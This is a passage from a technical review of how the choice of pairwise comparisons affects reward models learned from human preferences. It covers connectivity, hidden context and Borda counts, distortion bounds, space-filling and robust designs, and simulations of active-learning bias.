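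Comparing only 0 with 1 happens to give the same slope, but for a true reward of x³ it would give 1, while pairs from the whole range would give 0.9. Using only this pair is the D-optimal design for a straight line because it has the largest difference vector. Each answer gives about six times as much information about the slope as an answer about a random pair. But a line can fit any answers to this one question perfectly, so collecting more answers will not reveal the peak at 0.6. Adding an x² term would not help, since the answers determine only the sum of the two weights.

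Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity to measure this weakness. For any two rewards the model could represent, they divide the mean squared gap between the rewards' predicted differences on the comparison set by the variance of the gap between the rewards over the target distribution. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs. It is low when two rewards predict similar differences on the comparison set but disagree over the target distribution, where the developer needs them.

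When the target is the whole range and the model is a straight line, comparing 0 with 1 has a connectivity of 12, compared with 2 for pairs from the whole range and 0.5 for pairs from either half. If the model may also use x², connectivity stays at 2 for pairs from the whole range but drops to zero for comparing 0 with 1. So it makes sense to calculate connectivity for a richer model than the one the developer plans to fit.

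Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test pairs and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity and gave 78%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had lower connectivity than SHP but larger reward differences, and gave the highest accuracy, 82%. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence because there are only four datasets, which differ in many other ways. The test labels also came from another reward model.

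### Respondents who disagree

Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no single reward describes them all. In direct comparisons, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

If the buyer asks about all three pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The fitted rewards are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

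If the buyer compares A only with B and with C, the fitted rewards are 0 for A and −0.41 for each of the others, so A ranks first. The model fits these answers exactly, so the data give no sign of a problem. Yet it predicts an even split between B and C, when in fact everyone prefers B. If the two pairs that involve A are equally common, B overtakes A once more than one in seven comparisons are between B and C.

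The comparisons alone don't determine which ranking is right, because they can be the same whether people's preferences are strong or weak. B is better on average if the majority only slightly prefers A to B and the minority strongly dislikes A, but A is better if the majority cares a lot and the minority hardly at all.

Changing the pool of options can have the same effect as changing the pairs. Suppose the buyer draws pairs at random, but the pool contains four near-identical versions of A alongside B and C. The versions of A split evenly against each other, so each wins 54% of its comparisons, while B wins 52%. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. A language model that writes six candidate answers may easily produce four versions of the same one.

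*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is vulnerable to near-duplicate options and proposes a weighted fit that counts similar options less. In an experiment with language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering, what instructions they had, or a lapse of attention. They prove that if pairs are uniformly random, answers are unlimited and every option has its own reward, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking them by their average probability of beating the others in the pool. This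 explains why B won when all pairs were equally common. The result does not cover the design in which every comparison included A, because there the options faced different opponents.

An option's Borda count is also its average percentile in people's own rankings of the pool, so it depends on what else is in the pool and doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.1 in utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 5. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.92, but 80% of users choose the answer that leaves it out.

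Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can rank options differently from average utility even when most people prefer the option with higher average utility in every pair. They also simulated options whose average utility runs from 0 to 1. Each option above 0.8 gives half the people twice its average utility and the rest nothing. An option with an average utility of 1 then has the same Borda count as one with 0.45, and the fitted rewards followed the Borda count closely.

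The instructions to annotators can be hidden context too. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, about half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 4%, and one trained on both 25%. A developer who chooses the mix of comparisons therefore also chooses how to trade helpfulness against safety, perhaps without realising it.

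Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward on the separate halves but 53% on the combined data. This drop revealed the conflict without labels for the two instructions. Another version scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, which reduced the jailbreak rate to 13%.

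Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited answers about every pair. Their proof assumes that each person always picks the option they prefer, so a strong preference produces the same answers as a weak one.

### How much utility the choice of pairs can cost

As with annotators of different reliability, occasional mistakes give some information about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyze how much this helps. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, and that a parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 4.6, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to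 the average utility a method achieves.

| Method and design | Worst-case distortion with unlimited data | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) | 2.3 |
| Fitted reward, independent draws of the two options, free choice of answer | At most D² | 5.5 |
| Fitted reward, language model must stay near its starting behaviour | Grows at least exponentially with β | |
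| Fitted reward, as above, with correlated draws of the two options | No bound | |
| Nash learning, any design that includes every pair | D | 2.3 |

Their argument for exponential growth uses three options, and a numerical example shows what goes wrong. Let β be 4.6. For 95% of people, a popular option has utility 1, a plain one 0.22 and a niche one 0. For the other 5%, the niche option has utility 1 and the others 0. The niche option beats the popular one 5.9% of the time, and the plain option beats it 5.0% of the time. Comparisons with the popular option therefore rank the niche option above the plain one, even though the plain option beats the niche one 70% of the time when the two are compared directly and has four times its average utility.

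If nearly every comparison includes the popular option, the niche option gets a higher reward than the plain one. This is harmless as long as the popular option is available, since it has the highest reward. But if the language model almost never writes the popular answer, and training penalises moving far from the model's original behaviour, the choice is between the other two answers, and training selects the niche one. In a similar example with β = 10, the loss can be more than a factor of 600.

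In the version with β = 4.6, one direct comparison of plain with niche for every 45 of plain with popular would be enough to put plain and niche in the right order. The example also relies on concentrating comparisons on an answer the language model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, so the exponential result may not apply to developers who sample them that way.

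Nash learning avoids the problem by not fitting a reward. It uses the win rate of each pair directly to look for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average. How often each pair was compared therefore matters only when data is limited. In that case, the number of comparisons the guarantee requires can grow with the inverse square of the rarest option's share.

Leaderboards face the same issue as reward models. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous language models and ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that for some correlated designs, the gap in average utility between the top-ranked model and the best one can be arbitrarily large, but they don't show that this has happened on Chatbot Arena.

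### Asking more people, or asking the same person again

The first row of the table applies to every design with one comparison per person. To see why, suppose 2.3% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. At β = 4.6, answers split 50:50 on every pair, so they can't be used to distinguish the special option from the others, even though its average utility is 2.3 times theirs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the limit holds at every sample size, even if the designer picks each pair based on earlier answers.

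This limit is a worst case, and a method can do better when people agree. Brodkey and colleagues study a method that gives different answers to different groups of users. At β = 4.6, the unavoidable part of the method's loss is at most 1.35 times the difference between a group's average utility if every member got their own favourite and its average utility under the best single policy for the whole group. That part of the loss is therefore zero if members share a favourite that the method is allowed to give them.

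In a test on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing pairs actively also improves the guarantee. If one option in each pair comes from the current policy and the other is random, the number of comparisons in the bound grows with m − 1, where m is the number of options, rather than with the number of possible pairs.

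Asking the same person again gives information that asking more people cannot. Suppose 40% of users gain 1 in utility from chatbot M rather than chatbot N, and 60% lose 0.5. M is better by 0.1 on average, but at β = 4.6 it gets only 45% of the votes. Adding voters would only make the estimate of that 45% more precise. Repeated votes from each person would show that the first group picks M 99% of the time and the second group 9%, and these rates reveal how strongly each group feels.

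Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats this takes. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. The obvious method, estimating each person's utility difference, limiting the estimate to between −1 and 1, and averaging over people, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per person and task. This is because a true difference of 1 can be underestimated but never overestimated. Better estimators need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, and no method can guarantee the right ranking with fewer.

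One of these estimators turns W wins in d repeats into (H_W − H_{d−W})/β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. With one or two repeats, its average has the same sign as the ordinary vote margin, so asking twice does not help. In the example with M and N, the estimator favours M only after about 20 repeats. A randomised version varies the number of repeats and needs a constant number on average.

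Both the theory and the count of 20 assume that a person's repeated choices between the same two answers are independent. But someone who sees the same pair again will probably remember their earlier choice, so the repeat will reveal little about how strongly they feel. Existing data also have too few votes per person for this design. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user, let alone three on the same question.

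### When the design does not matter

With unlimited data, the choice of comparisons does not affect the learned reward if some parameter setting reproduces every choice probability and the comparisons are varied enough to determine that setting. Pukdee and colleagues prove recovery only for pairs in the comparison set. Predictions about other pairs depend on the form of the reward also being correct for those pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, whose reward stands for whatever annotators respond to in the sampled answers.

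A developer can even make the Bradley-Terry model true by construction. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred answer comes from one source and the rejected answer independently from another. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second does. Suppose half the preferred answers contain a bulleted list, a fifth of the rejected ones do, and the sources don't otherwise differ. A list then adds 1.39 to the reward, whether or not anyone likes lists. So the reward may not be useful even when the choice model is correct. The two answers also aren't independent if someone writes the preferred one by editing the rejected one.

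A fitted reward model can rank the options correctly even when the sizes of its rewards are wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option, under a mild condition on that distribution's shape. An option that divides opinion more than the others, such as the Pell Grant, violates the assumption of identical distributions. The proof also assumes that pairs are chosen uniformly at random, so it does not apply to designs that compare different options against different sets of alternatives.

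A buyer who doubts these conditions can fit the model separately to different parts of the comparison set. In the example with answer lengths, pairs of short answers give a slope of 1.75 and pairs of long answers give a slope of −0.75. With a few hundred comparisons in each part, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer who has only compared the shortest answer with the longest cannot run this check.

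## Theory of spreading the questions: space-filling and model-robust designs

A space-filling design spreads the questions over the whole range of options, which can help avoid missing a bend in the reward. Most of the theory comes from computer experiments, where each run of a slow simulation gives one value of an unknown function. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2014) recommends these designs when the experimenter knows little in advance about which model will suit the data, because they leave that choice open.

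A simulation gives the same output every time, so repeating a run is pointless. People's answers vary, so the theory only partly applies to human comparisons.

### Three definitions of an even spread

- A maximin design places its points so that the smallest distance between any two of them, the separation distance, is as large as possible.
- A minimax design places its points so that no option in the region is far from the nearest one. It minimises the largest such gap, the fill distance.
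- A Latin hypercube design with n points divides the range of each feature into n equal intervals and puts exactly one point in each interval.

Suppose there is one feature, running from −1 to 1, and we can choose three options. The maximin design uses −1, 0 and 1, and the minimax design uses −2/3, 0 and 2/3. The minimax points also form a Latin hypercube, with each point in the middle of one of three equal intervals.

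Maximin designs tend to push points towards the boundary. A randomly generated Latin hypercube can place all its points close to a diagonal. For the firm in the earlier examples, this could mean that the answers with the most sources are also the longest, so the firm could not separate the effect of sources from the effect of length. Designers therefore usually search among Latin hypercubes for one that also keeps its points far apart.

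The exact criterion may not matter much. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, tested five kinds of optimised design on four functions with three to nine inputs, and none was consistently the most accurate. They also cite evidence that maximin Latin hypercubes are worse than random designs for estimating how fast the correlation between two points fades with distance. This is probably because a maximin design has no points close together.

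### Spreading options or spreading comparisons

A comparison involves two options, so the designer has to decide what to spread. One approach is to spread the options evenly across their range and then pair them. If the pairing is random, half the pairs are less than 29% of the range apart, and comparing such similar options gives little information.

The other approach is to spread the difference vectors. For choices between lotteries, Chen and Liu (2026) show in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* that a comparison adds no new direction if its difference vector is a combination of earlier ones. They recommend vectors that are as close to perpendicular as possible. Their recommendation resembles E-optimality, but it doesn't use the choice probabilities, so it needs no guess about people's preferences.

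However, a difference vector fully describes a comparison only if the reward is linear in the features. Comparing one source with three gives the same difference vector as comparing six with eight, although two extra sources may be worth much less when there are already six. Chen and Liu avoid this problem by giving each possible payoff its own unknown utility. A designer who works with ordinary features has to vary where the pair lies in feature space as well as how far apart its options are.

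This amounts to spreading points in the space of pairs, which has twice as many dimensions as the space of single options. The squared distance between two comparisons is the squared distance between their first options plus the squared distance between their second options. This sum equals twice the squared distance between the pairs' midpoints plus half the squared distance between their difference vectors. Swapping the options within a comparison doesn't change the question, so the designer should compute the distance with one comparison in both orders and use the smaller value.

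With text, people can normally compare only answers to the same prompt. The designer therefore has to spread the prompts first, and then the answers within each prompt.

### The cost of coverage

Fill distance limits how wrong a flexible model can be between the sampled points. Deng and colleagues explain this for a Gaussian process, a model that assumes only that similar options have similar values. If the observations are exact, the largest error anywhere in the region is at most a constant times a power of the fill distance times a measure of how rough the true function is. If the model assumes a smoother function than the true one, the bound also rises when some points are much closer together than the fill distance, so clustered points can weaken the bound as well as gaps.

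A small fill distance quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and every possible option must be within 0.1 of a sampled option on every feature. This takes 5 sampled options with one feature, 25 with two, and about 9.8 million with ten. With a 768-number embedding, it takes a number of options that is 537 digits long. Covering all pairs of options squares these numbers.

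Lin and Tang call covering a high-dimensional space with few points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". They suggest covering the combinations of a few features at a time. For example, with four features at three levels each, nine options can include every combination of levels for any two features exactly once, while a complete set would need 81 options. The nine options leave out most three-way combinations, so this works only if interactions among three or more features are small.

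Knowing which features interact helps more. If ten features form five pairs and interact only within those pairs, 25 suitably arranged options can cover every combination of levels within each pair, with five levels per feature. Deng and colleagues report that designs based on such groups give better predictions than ordinary space-filling designs when the grouping is right.

### What coverage means for text

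A designer can create a gamble or a description of a flat with any chosen attributes, but most points in an embedding space do not correspond to any text, so the design has to cover a pool of real prompts and answers. A common method, k-centre selection, starts with any text in the pool and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. The fill distance of the chosen set over the pool is at most twice the smallest possible for that number of texts. However, the method favours outliers, which may be garbled text.

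An embedding's individual coordinates rarely have a clear meaning, so there is little reason to spread points evenly along each one, as a Latin hypercube does. Distances can also become uninformative. If 768 features were independent and uniform, the distances between random options would typically be within about 2% of their average, and nearly every design would look equally spread out. Distances vary more in real embeddings because the coordinates are correlated.

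A harder problem is that embedding distance may not reflect the qualities people care about. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may have almost the same embedding, even though one recommends ten times the safe dose. Questions spread across the embedding space would then cover many topics and writing styles without comparing a correct dose with a wrong one. A reward that differs sharply between such close answers is very rough, so the error bound guarantees little even when the fill distance is small.

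### Variance and bias

Spreading can help even when the developer plans to fit a simple model. George Box and Norman Draper showed why in 1959 for experiments where the fitted polynomial has a lower degree than the true one. They averaged the squared prediction error over the region of interest and split it into variance, which comes from noisy observations, and squared bias, which comes from the missing terms. The bias is smallest when the design's moments, the averages of powers and products of the features, match those of the region.

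For a comparison version, let the true reward be ax + cx³ for x between −1 and 1, and let the model be a straight line, wx. As in the example with answer lengths, suppose people report the reward difference directly, with noise of variance s². With unlimited data, least squares gives

w = a + c · E[(x − x′)(x³ − x′³)] / E[(x − x′)²],

where E is the average over the pairs in the comparison set. For pairs from the whole region, the ratio of the two averages is 0.6. Any design with the same ratio gives the best straight line for that region, while comparing −1 with 1 gives a ratio of 1.

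| Comparisons | Squared bias | Variance after n answers | Departures from a straight line that the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 with 1 | 0.076c² | 0.083s²/n | None |
| Random pairs of evenly spread options | 0.023c² | 0.5s²/n | Any kind |
| Each evenly spread option with its mirror image, x with −x | 0.023c² | 0.25s²/n | Those that change sign with x, such as x³ |
| −0.77 with 0.77 | 0.023c² | 0.139s²/n | None |

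These errors are for a single option's reward. The squared error in the difference between two random options is twice as large.

Comparing the endpoints is best when there are few answers, because it has the smallest variance. Random pairs do better once n exceeds about 7.8s²/c². When choices are close to 50:50, one choice is about as informative as a measurement with s² = 4, so the threshold is about 31/c². That is 125 comparisons if c is 0.5, but about 3,100 if c is 0.1. Spreading is therefore more likely to be better when the budget is large or the model is badly wrong.

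A design can also reduce bias without spreading the questions evenly. Comparing −0.77 with 0.77 has the same bias as random pairs and needs less than a third as many answers for the same variance. But the designer has to know that the missing term is cubic to find this pair, and answers to this one comparison cannot reveal that the reward is curved. Mirror-image pairs are a compromise, with half the variance of random pairs. They can reveal a cubic term but not a quadratic one, because x² is the same for both options. Comparisons between opposite flats miss two-way interactions for the same reason.

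Box and Draper also concluded that the best design is close to the one that minimises bias alone, unless variance is much larger than bias. Likewise, in the example, if the designer can use only one symmetric pair and n is such that bias and variance are equal at the optimum, the best pair is −0.81 and 0.81, which is much closer to the minimum-bias pair than to the endpoints.

The choice between space-filling criteria can matter when there are few options. Comparing all pairs from the maximin set −1, 0 and 1 gives a squared bias of 0.076c², no better than comparing the endpoints alone, because x³ equals x at all three points. The three-point minimax set gives 0.031c². With eleven options, the maximin set gives 0.027c² and the minimax set gives 0.023c².

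### Spreading over the right region

The region in Box and Draper's result has to be the target distribution. Suppose training pushes the language model towards long answers, so the reward model only has to rank options between 0.5 and 1. Random pairs from the whole range, −1 to 1, then have a squared bias of 0.028c² on those options. Comparing −1 with 1 gives 0.013c² and also has less variance, so its total error is lower than that of the random pairs at every sample size. Random pairs from the target range give only 0.002c².

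An even spread over options that will never be used is therefore as unrepresentative as a set of extremes. Deng and colleagues describe weighted space-filling designs, which place more points where the designer expects to need them. One version treats the points as charged particles that repel each other, and sets the charges so that the density of points follows the target density.

Pairs sampled at random from the target distribution match its moments on average, without any calculation. This gives random selection an advantage when the model is wrong, provided the pool resembles the target. A design that spreads points evenly over the embedding space gives up some of that advantage, because it samples the rare parts of the pool as densely as the common ones.

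### Designing for several models

A designer who can list the plausible models only needs a design that works well for those models. A design's efficiency under a model is the number of answers that the best design for that model would need, divided by the number this design needs to reach the same precision. A maximin-efficiency design maximizes the lowest efficiency across the listed models. It is different from the maximin distance design, despite the similar name.

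Suppose the list contains two models, the line wx and the curve wx + vx³, and people are nearly indifferent between the options. Comparing only −1 with 1 is fully efficient for the line but useless for the curve, because it cannot separate w from v. The D-optimal design for the curve divides the questions equally between that pair and −0.58 with 0.58, and is 67% efficient for the line. The maximin-efficiency design gives 74% of the questions to the endpoints and 26% to −0.65 with 0.65. It is 85% efficient under both models, so protecting against a cubic term requires about 18% more answers.

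A composite criterion instead sums several objectives, such as the logarithms of the efficiencies, with weights that the designer chooses. One objective can be resemblance to the target. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Tang, Sloman and Kaski that subtracts a penalty from the expected information gain when the selected data differ from a reference test set. The method requires such a test set.

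Robust designs for misspecified logistic models consider a whole class of departures from the assumed model instead of the list. The designer assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the modelled reward difference plus an unknown function of limited average size, and minimises the average or largest error such functions could cause. As with classical designs, the designer also needs a guess or range for the weights.

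Without further restrictions on the unknown function, any fixed list of questions has an unbounded worst-case error over a continuous range. The function could be zero everywhere except at the listed options, so that its average size is negligible but it distorts every answer by any amount. A mild version could happen in practice if readers dismiss any answer with no sources. A firm that always compares zero sources with six would then mistake the penalty for having none for the ordinary value of a source. Choosing the exact options at random within small ranges helps, because a narrow spike would affect few of the questions. Abdulsamad and colleagues note that Waite and Woods studied such random designs in 2022, but that Waite and Woods's theory covers only linear models.

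### Reweighting and random questions

A developer can also correct an unrepresentative comparison set after collecting it by using importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution to the likelihood by the pair's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the design. With unlimited data, the model then converges to the best-fitting reward for the target distribution.

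Weighting the answers to match the target increases variance. Suppose 90% of the target pairs are short answers and 10% are long ones, but the developer asked about each equally often. The weights are then 1.8 and 0.2, and 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. If only 10% of the questions had been about short answers, the weights would be 9 and 0.11, and the 1,000 answers would give about as much precision as 120. If the model is right, the weighting adds this variance without any benefit.

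Weighting also cannot recover pairs that the design never selects. An active method that always asks the highest-scoring question gives every other pair a probability of zero. The simplest remedy is to draw a fixed share of the questions at random from the target distribution; if that share is 20%, for example, no weight can exceed 5.

Random questions do little to improve the fitted reward unless the developer also reweights the comparisons or changes the model. In the cubic example, replacing 20% of the endpoint comparisons with random pairs only reduces the squared bias from 0.076c² to 0.072c², because an average endpoint pair has six times the influence of a random one. Full reweighting would remove the excess bias, but only by giving the endpoint comparisons zero weight.

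The random share can still test the model fairly, but a small share may miss errors that matter. Suppose a developer collects 800 endpoint comparisons and 200 random ones, with choices near 50:50. The slopes from the two groups differ by 0.4c, which exceeds two standard errors only if c is above about 0.9. Yet spreading all 1,000 comparisons would beat using only the endpoints when c is above 0.18. So a developer who waits for clear evidence of misfit before spreading the questions may wait too long.

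### A Bayesian criterion for a model the designer distrusts

Abdulsamad and colleagues propose a way to choose questions without listing the alternative models. They imagine an adversary who changes the joint distribution of parameters and answers to make the experiment as uninformative as possible, while staying within a fixed average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the assumed model. The designer picks the experiment that is most informative in the worst case.

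The solution has a parameter α between 0 and 1 that represents trust in the model. At α = 1, the criterion is the ordinary expected information gain, and as α approaches 0, the value it assigns to every experiment approaches zero. When α is close to 1, the criterion is approximately the expected gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain, so it penalises experiments that are very informative only under some outcomes. The method also raises the likelihood to the power α when it updates the estimates, so at α = 0.5 two identical answers move the estimate as far as one normally would.

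The researchers tested this on 10,000 simulated experiments for each of two problems. In a linear regression, the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. In an A/B test, which estimates the success rates of two versions of something, the counts varied more than the model assumed.

| Problem and design | Error at α = 1 | Lowest error at a smaller α |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, best design | 0.257 | 0.247 |
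| Regression, random design | 0.682 | 0.462 |
| A/B test, best design | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| A/B test, random design | 0.109 | 0.090 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors in the estimated parameters. Random designs also improved, so part of the benefit came from the more cautious update rather than from better questions. In the regression, the best design improved by only 4%.

In the A/B test, the number of subjects assigned to version A fell from 41 out of 100 to zero as α fell from 1 to 0.15. This gave a low average error in the two estimated rates, but testing only version B would be a poor way to find out which version is better. A design can therefore be robust in this sense without spreading subjects across the options.

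Both tests also used models that misspecified only the noise, not the average response, so they provide no evidence about models that omit a curve or interaction. Neither test involved pairwise comparisons. The designer has to choose α before seeing any data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues leave open how to adjust it as answers arrive.

### Why flexible models spread the questions themselves

In the earlier examples, information criteria select extreme pairs because the assumed reward is a straight line. The same criteria spread the questions out when the reward is more flexible. A Gaussian process preference model, for example, treats the rewards of all options as jointly normal, with correlations that fall as options get farther apart. It then uses a rule such as Bradley-Terry to turn reward differences into choices.

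Suppose options lie between 0 and 1, each reward has a prior variance of 1, and the correlation between two rewards at distance t is exp(−12.5t²). The variance of the reward difference is 0.79 for options 0.2 apart, 1.91 for options 0.5 apart and 2.00 for options at opposite ends. Widening the gap from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the variance by only 5%, whereas it would quadruple the variance if the reward were linear. Once two options are far enough apart that their rewards are nearly uncorrelated, there is almost no reason to prefer the extremes.

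Under this model, asking a new question can also be more informative than repeating an old one. With s² = 4, one answer comparing 0 with 1 reduces the variance of that reward difference to 1.33. The variance for comparing 0.5 with 1 is still 1.75, so that question is now more informative. Under a straight-line model, comparing 0 with 1 would remain the most informative question however often people had answered it.

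Lin and Tang describe an exact link between space-filling design and classical optimal design when measurements are direct. As the correlations in a Gaussian process become weak, a maximin distance design becomes D-optimal and also maximises the entropy of the observations. Outside that limit, the two approaches differ in how flexible a reward the designer assumes.

Lin and Tang point out that designs based on a Gaussian process require the correlation parameters before there are any data, so the designer has to assume them. If the designer assumes that correlation fades too slowly with distance, the model may have little uncertainty about a region after only a few distant questions. If the designer assumes that it fades too quickly, each answer provides almost no information about other options, and covering the space takes as many questions as it would without assuming any correlation.

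### Adding detail as answers accumulate

A designer can start with a simple reward and refine it instead of fixing its flexibility in advance. Chen and Liu do this for one person's utility of money. They assume that utility rises with money, that each extra pound adds no more than the last, and that the slope has an upper limit. They approximate the utility curve with straight segments between N breakpoints, which are the payoffs in the lotteries.

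Their error bound for N breakpoints and K comparisons has two parts. Using straight segments contributes an error of order 1/N, and noisy choices contribute an error of order √(N/K). Adding breakpoints reduces the first part but leaves fewer comparisons to estimate each utility. If both rates hold, the best number of breakpoints grows as the cube root of K, so it doubles when the number of comparisons increases eightfold.

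Their proposed questionnaire proceeds in rounds. A round with N breakpoints asks N − 1 questions whose difference vectors are as diverse as possible, plus one question that introduces a new payoff, for instance in the middle of the widest gap. If the first round has three breakpoints, the twentieth has 22, and by its end the questionnaire has collected 250 comparisons, only about 11 per breakpoint. This adds breakpoints faster than the cube-root rule recommends.

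The proof also assumes, when bounding the noise error, that the smallest eigenvalue of the average information matrix stays fixed as N grows. But this eigenvalue cannot exceed 2/(N − 1), because each difference vector has a squared length of at most 2, divided among N − 1 directions. The bound on the noise error is therefore at least of order N/√K, which does not shrink under the proposed schedule. The original rate may still be right, since each utility gets about K/N comparisons, but the proof does not establish it. A cautious designer would ask more questions in each round before adding another breakpoint.

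## Simulations with a known true reward

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward, generates answers from it and measures how far the fitted model is from it. This is impossible with real respondents because nobody knows their true reward. Researchers have simulated models of the wrong form, wrong guesses about the weights and unreliable answers, and the best design differs among these cases.

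### Active selection when the model has the wrong form

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* begins with direct measurements instead of choices. The true curve is quadratic in an input x between 0 and 100, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 100. The learner fits a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. Active selection measures where the expected information gain is highest under the fitted model. Random sampling draws x uniformly from the whole range, which matches the target distribution. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. The loss was the negative log-likelihood of new observations from the target distribution, which is high when the fitted model assigns them low probability.

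When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, active selection lowered the loss faster than random sampling, and both methods ended at the same loss. When it fitted a straight line, active selection ended with a higher loss. The researchers call this active learning bias and measure it as the percentage by which the loss exceeds that of the best-fitting model for the target distribution.

With unlimited data, active selection for a straight line measures only at 0 and 100. If the true curve is quadratic, we can calculate that the line through its two ends has six times the mean squared error of the best line for the range. The researchers also simulated fitting a quadratic to a cubic curve, for which the same calculation gives a ratio of 3.3. Active selection did no lasting harm to the cubic model, which was more flexible than the quadratic truth required, so in this problem allowing too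 much curvature was safer than allowing too little.

The bias grew with the degree of misspecification, which the researchers define as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model over the target distribution. In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative x does not depend on earlier measurements, so the learner would choose the same points whatever the true curve was. A more curved truth makes those unrepresentative points more misleading. The researchers had expected the bias to grow because a more mistaken model would lead the learner to measure in worse places, but they point out that this cannot be the reason here. The pattern was the same when they just confined x to part of its range.

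They then turned to choices between a gamble and getting nothing for certain. The 200 gambles each had one possible gain G, with probability p, and one possible loss L. In the fitted model, a version of expected utility theory, the gamble is worth

V = pG^α − (1 − p)|L|^α,

and the chance that a person accepts it follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with V as the reward difference. The only unknown is α. The simulated choosers followed cumulative prospect theory, which distorts the probabilities and multiplies the loss term by a loss-aversion factor, drawn between 1 and 2.

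The fitted model assigns a value of zero to an even chance of winning or losing $10 for every α, so it always predicts that people accept this gamble half the time. A chooser with a loss-aversion factor of 1.5 and the other two parameters at 0.5 accepts it 33% of the time. Asking about this gamble would reveal the error, but active selection would never choose it because the prediction is the same for every α, which makes the expected information gain zero.

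When the choosers followed expected utility theory, both methods came close to the lowest possible loss on the 200 gambles, and active selection reached that level sooner. When the choosers followed prospect theory, active selection had a systematically higher loss than random sampling over the 100 questions. Bias again tended to increase with misspecification, though the relationship was weaker than in the regression.

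### Why assuming noisier answers reduced the harm

The researchers repeated the regression with a model that assumed a noise level of 1,000 instead of the true 100, and the bias disappeared. The new assumption also slightly changed the choice of measurement points. To separate the two effects, they kept the original points and changed only the assumed noise. The bias fell by almost the same amount, so almost all of the improvement came from the noise assumption rather than the choice of points.

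They suggest that assuming more noise makes the model less misspecified, because the largest divergence in their simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85. But even a model that fits the curve perfectly has a divergence of 1.81 if it assumes ten times too much noise. So for a nearly straight curve, assuming more noise makes the model more misspecified by this measure.

A simpler explanation is that the loss divides squared errors by the assumed noise variance, so raising that variance a hundredfold greatly reduces the penalty for the same wrong line. Suppose the best line's mean squared error is twice the true noise variance. With unlimited data, active selection then has a loss 71% above the best line's if the model assumes a noise level of 100, and 0.6% above it if the model assumes 1,000. The fitted line is the same in both cases. Assuming more noise may help a developer who cares about predicted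 probabilities, but it would not help one who wants to know where the reward peaks.

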